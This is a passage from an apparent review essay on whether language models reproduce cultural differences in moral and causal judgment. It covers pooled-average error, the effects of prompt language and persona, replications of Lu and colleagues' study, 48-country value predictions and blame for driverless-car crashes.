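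(1/K) Σ (m − μₖ)² = (m − μ̄)² + (1/K) Σ (μₖ − μ̄)²

The left side is the model's average squared error against the separate populations, which is 4 in the example. The right side is the sum of the model's squared error against the pooled average, which is 0, and the spread between the populations, which is 4. A researcher who compares the model only with the pooled average finds an error of 0. No single answer can reduce the spread, so a model can match both populations only by answering differently for each.

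Several results described earlier have this limitation. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compared models with preferences aggregated across the world. Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's stated percentages had an error of only 0.13 on family values, but they measured that error against pooled answers from 32 countries. Neither comparison shows how closely a model matched people in any particular country.

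A pooled average also depends on whom the researchers recruited. If 90% of the respondents came from the population that averages 2, the pooled average would be 2.4, and a model could score well while missing the other population's average by almost 4 points.

### Translating, naming a nationality and changing the model

Researchers have tried to elicit another culture's answers in three ways, and a change in the answers means something different in each case.

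| What the researcher changes | Example | What could explain different answers |
|---|---|---|
| The language of the prompt | The same story in English and in Chinese | The texts the model learned from in each language, or a translation that altered the question |
| The nationality the model is told to adopt | An English prompt that asks for the answers of an average person in China | What the model has learned about Chinese people, including stereotypes |
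| The model | The same prompt for an American and a Chinese company's model | The languages in the training data, but also the model's size, its later training and the company's policies |

Naming a nationality is a persona prompt, so it carries the risk of caricature that other demographic personas do. Translation has a complication of its own, because changing the language can affect people's answers even when their culture stays the same. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) describes evidence that people make more utilitarian choices when they read a dilemma in a foreign language, perhaps because it arouses less emotion. (The study itself compares ChatGPT and Claude with 1,675 Iranian bilinguals on 12 dilemmas, so its human answers come from one culture.)

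A fourth possibility is to change where the person in the story lives. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* separately varied the country and the language of the text in a description of someone with possible depression. GPT-4o's average depression rating was higher when the text was in English than in Chinese (68.2 against 66.7), and higher when the person lived in China than in the United States (68.6 against 66.3). The topic is mental health, not blame, but these opposite effects suggest that a Chinese text and a Chinese setting are not interchangeable ways of making a prompt more Chinese.

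### The same questions in English and Chinese

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) conducted the best-known study of prompt language, *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*. They gave GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, a set of measures from cultural psychology. Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, reports that the researchers ran each measure 100 times each in English and Chinese, using a fresh session every time.

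Four tasks concerned social orientation, i.e. how far people put the group before the individual. In one of them, the models chose between pairs of circles that overlapped more or less, to show how close a person is to relatives or colleagues. The other three tasks concerned cognitive style:

- In the attribution task, the models read vignettes about someone's behavior and rated how far personality and environment had caused it.
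- In a logic task, they judged arguments that were valid but had absurd conclusions, such as that cigarettes are healthy because they are made of plants and everything made of plants is healthy.
- In a prediction task, they estimated how likely things were to change, for example whether two children who fight in kindergarten might become lovers as adults.

The models gave more weight to the situation in the attribution task when prompted in Chinese, and more to personality when prompted in English. Results on the other tasks also matched what cultural psychologists would expect. In Chinese, the models chose circles with more overlap, rejected more of the absurd arguments and judged change to be more likely.

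Lu and colleagues then kept the prompts in English but told the model it was an average person born and living in China. Its answers moved close to those it gave to the Chinese prompts. An instruction can therefore produce much the same shift as a translation, but this result doesn't show that either set of answers resembles those of people in China.

The researchers do not appear to have collected human answers to the same items, which they would have needed to compare the sizes of the differences. They compared only the direction of the models' differences with the direction that earlier research had found in people, which is a much weaker test. In the example where the two populations average 2 and 6, a model that answers 3.9 for the first and 4.1 for the second gets the direction right but misses each average by 1.9 points.

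The researchers told Dolan that their effects were medium to large by the standards of behavioral science. But standardized effects are inflated when responses vary too little, and that may well have happened here. *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs* (Sun and Wang, 2025), a critique, lists the study's temperature as 0.

### A replication with eight models

Sun and Wang also ran their own version of the tasks, writing new items and prompts because they could not get the originals. Their attribution task had 30 vignettes instead of 12, each followed by four statements to rate from 1 to 7. They gave it to four American and four Chinese models, including newer versions of GPT and ERNIE.

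Averaged over all eight models, the ratings were only 0.02 points higher in Chinese than in English (d = 0.02). Five models showed no significant difference. Qwen's ratings were 0.57 points higher in Chinese, while GPT's and ERNIE's were about 0.18 points lower. Sun and Wang conclude that the cultural tendencies Lu and colleagues reported are fragile and depend on the particular model and task.

The replication is weaker evidence against the original finding than its larger size suggests. The differences it reports appear to be averages across all four statements about each vignette, although some statements concern personality and others the situation. If a Chinese prompt raised the ratings for the situation by half a point and lowered those for personality by half a point, the average would stay the same. Unless Sun and Wang reversed the scores for one kind of statement, these averages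 can't show the shift they were looking for.

The instructions may also have suppressed it. An attribution task is supposed to measure what respondents assume when a story doesn't specify the cause, but a sample prompt tells the models to use only the information in the scenario, to assume nothing about a person's character or cultural background, and to answer 4 if the scenario gives too little information.

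Sun and Wang say the attribution prompts asked for the answers of an "average Chinese person" in both languages. In the original study, a similar instruction alone made English answers resemble Chinese ones, so one would expect a small difference between languages. But the prompts without a role gave similar results, so the instruction can't be the whole explanation. On balance, the replication shows that translating a prompt doesn't change a model's attributions in every reasonable set-up, just as other changes of wording have unpredictable effects.

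### Does a Chinese model explain lateness differently?

In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 the same tasks in both languages to separate the effect of the prompt's language from that of the model's origin. Kaiping Peng also co-wrote the 1994 study. In the attribution task, the model rates ten possible reasons why an employee keeps arriving late. The researchers collected 100 replies for each combination of model and language and averaged the ratings into two scores, one for causes in the individual and one for collective causes.

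| | Individual causes | Collective causes |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | 4.75 | 3.17 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 2.81 |
| Chinese prompts, both models | 4.68 | 3.05 |
| English prompts, both models | 4.74 | 2.93 |

ERNIE rated both individual and collective causes higher than GPT-4o did. A model with a more Chinese way of explaining behavior should have rated collective causes higher and individual causes lower. Perhaps ERNIE tends to give higher ratings in general.

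The differences between prompt languages are in the direction expected from human research, but they are only 0.06 and 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. For individual causes, prompt language made a significant difference only for ERNIE. Individual causes score at least 1.5 points higher than collective ones in every row of the table, so neither using a Chinese model nor prompting in Chinese came close to reversing this order.

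Hu and colleagues did not collect human answers either, so these ratings can't show which model's answers are closer to those of employees in China or the United States. All 400 replies concern one story, and another story could give a different pattern.

The researchers conclude from this and seven other tasks that models do not share their developers' culture or switch cultures when the language changes. This is a fair description of the results on their tasks. For example, in a sorting task, GPT-4o preferred to pair things by relationship, such as a seagull with the sky, more than ERNIE did, although that preference is typical of East Asians. But one model from each country is too few to generalize about American and Chinese models.

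Hu and colleagues also give a reason why translation might matter less than one would expect. They cite research on the internal workings of models which found that different languages largely share the same internal concepts, which are centered on English. If so, a question in Chinese may activate much the same associations as its English translation. By contrast, MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds* stresses that the models in the study by Lu and colleagues process a Chinese prompt directly in Chinese.

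### Predicting the values of 48 countries

A model's prediction about a named country is easier to check, because researchers can ask people there. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions for 48 countries with survey answers from 90,802 people.

The survey measures six values: care, equality, proportionality (rewards that match merit), loyalty, authority and purity. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* that the researchers asked several GPT models how the average person in each country would rate the same statements from 1 to 5, and repeated each question ten times. They ran similar tests on Llama models and Gemini Pro.

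The models overestimated how much people care about these values overall in Western countries such as the United States and Canada, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. In most countries, they underestimated how much people care about equality and purity. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

These models distinguished between the countries, but their errors made non-Western people seem less concerned about morality than they are. Describing the models as merely too Western doesn't explain this pattern, because a model that projected American answers onto everyone would make the same prediction for Morocco as for the United States.

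The researchers also tested whether prompting in English caused the underestimates. They surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language and prompted the models in the local languages, including Arabic and Urdu. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations, even when the prompts both named the country and were in the local language.

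People answered the survey online, so they may be more educated and more globally connected than others in their countries. Zewail and colleagues weighted the answers by age and sex, but that can't fully correct for differences in internet access. Because the task was to predict ratings of general statements, the results don't show how well the models would predict blame in a particular story.

### Trolley problems in a hundred languages

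*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), the largest multilingual comparison, does use stories. It is based on the Moral Machine, which collected 40 million human responses from more than 200 countries, and it tested 19 models on trolley dilemmas in more than 100 languages. Most models did not agree strongly with people's preferences, but they did about as well in languages with little training text as in widely used ones.

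The second finding doesn't show that a model adapts to the people who speak each language, because a model can score equally across languages without adapting. For example, a model that always answers 4 has the same error for a population averaging 2 as for one averaging 6. To test adaptation, a researcher would compare the change in the model's answers between two languages with the change in people's answers.

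A language only roughly identifies a population. The Moral Machine recorded preferences by country, but people speak English, Spanish and Arabic in many countries, and people in India or Switzerland speak several languages. A researcher who prompts a model in English therefore has to choose which countries' answers to compare with the model's. Participants in the Moral Machine also judged whom a car should spare, which is a different question from who caused a crash or deserves blame for it.

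### Who caused the crash?

In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated published experiments on whether people judge driverless cars more harshly than human drivers. They asked about blame and causation, and had human answers from both China and the United States.

The Chinese experiment describes a partly automated car that kills a pedestrian, with either the human driver or the automated system at fault. In the original study, 325 Chinese participants rated from 1 to 10 how much the driver, or the system and its manufacturer, caused the death and deserved blame for it. Chu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same text in Chinese, in about 90 separate chats for each version.

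| Rating (1–10) | Human driver | Automated system | Difference | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame, people | 7.42 | 7.92 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Blame, GPT-4 | 8.30 | 9.01 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Causation, people | 7.22 | 7.90 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Causation, GPT-4 | 9.32 | 9.73 | 0.41 | 0.75 |

GPT-4 judged the machine more harshly than the human driver, as the Chinese participants did. GPT-3.5's judgments of the two did not differ significantly. On causation, the difference in points between the machine and the human driver was smaller for GPT-4 than for people, but GPT-4's effect size (d) was twice as large because its ratings varied so little. GPT-4 also rated both drivers much higher than people did, which left less room for a difference.

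Chu and colleagues ran the American experiment in English. It used four other accidents, such as a tree falling in front of a car. GPT-4 again judged the machine's actions more harshly, as American participants had. Both models and a new group of people showed the same bias in a newly written crash story, so the models can't simply have been repeating published results.

The bias therefore appears in two languages and matches the direction found in two countries. But the experiments differ in their stories and most of their questions, as well as in country and language. If GPT-4 came closer to people in one experiment than in the other, the reason could be Chinese culture, the Chinese language or the difference in stories. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give both sets of stories to people in both countries and to the models in both languages.

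### The missing cross-cultural test

No published study appears to have compared models with people from several cultures on the same causal vignettes. Chu and colleagues have human causal ratings for a story from only one country, and Hu and colleagues have no human ratings of their own. MoCa's human answers came from two English-speaking countries, and nobody seems to have collected answers to the same stories elsewhere.

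Researchers could test this by translating MoCa's matched pairs of stories into Chinese, having other translators put them back into English to check for changes in meaning, and collecting answers in China and the United States. They would then give each model the stories in both languages, with the prompt naming no nationality, an American one or a Chinese one, for a total of six conditions per model. If naming a Chinese nationality moved the answers toward those of Chinese respondents but changing the language did not, translating a prompt would be a poor way to estimate Chinese opinion.

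The human participants in such a study should include bilingual people in each country, half of them randomly assigned to read the stories in each language. If their answers also changed with the language, a model whose answers changed in the same way would be reproducing an effect of language on people, not necessarily a difference between cultures.
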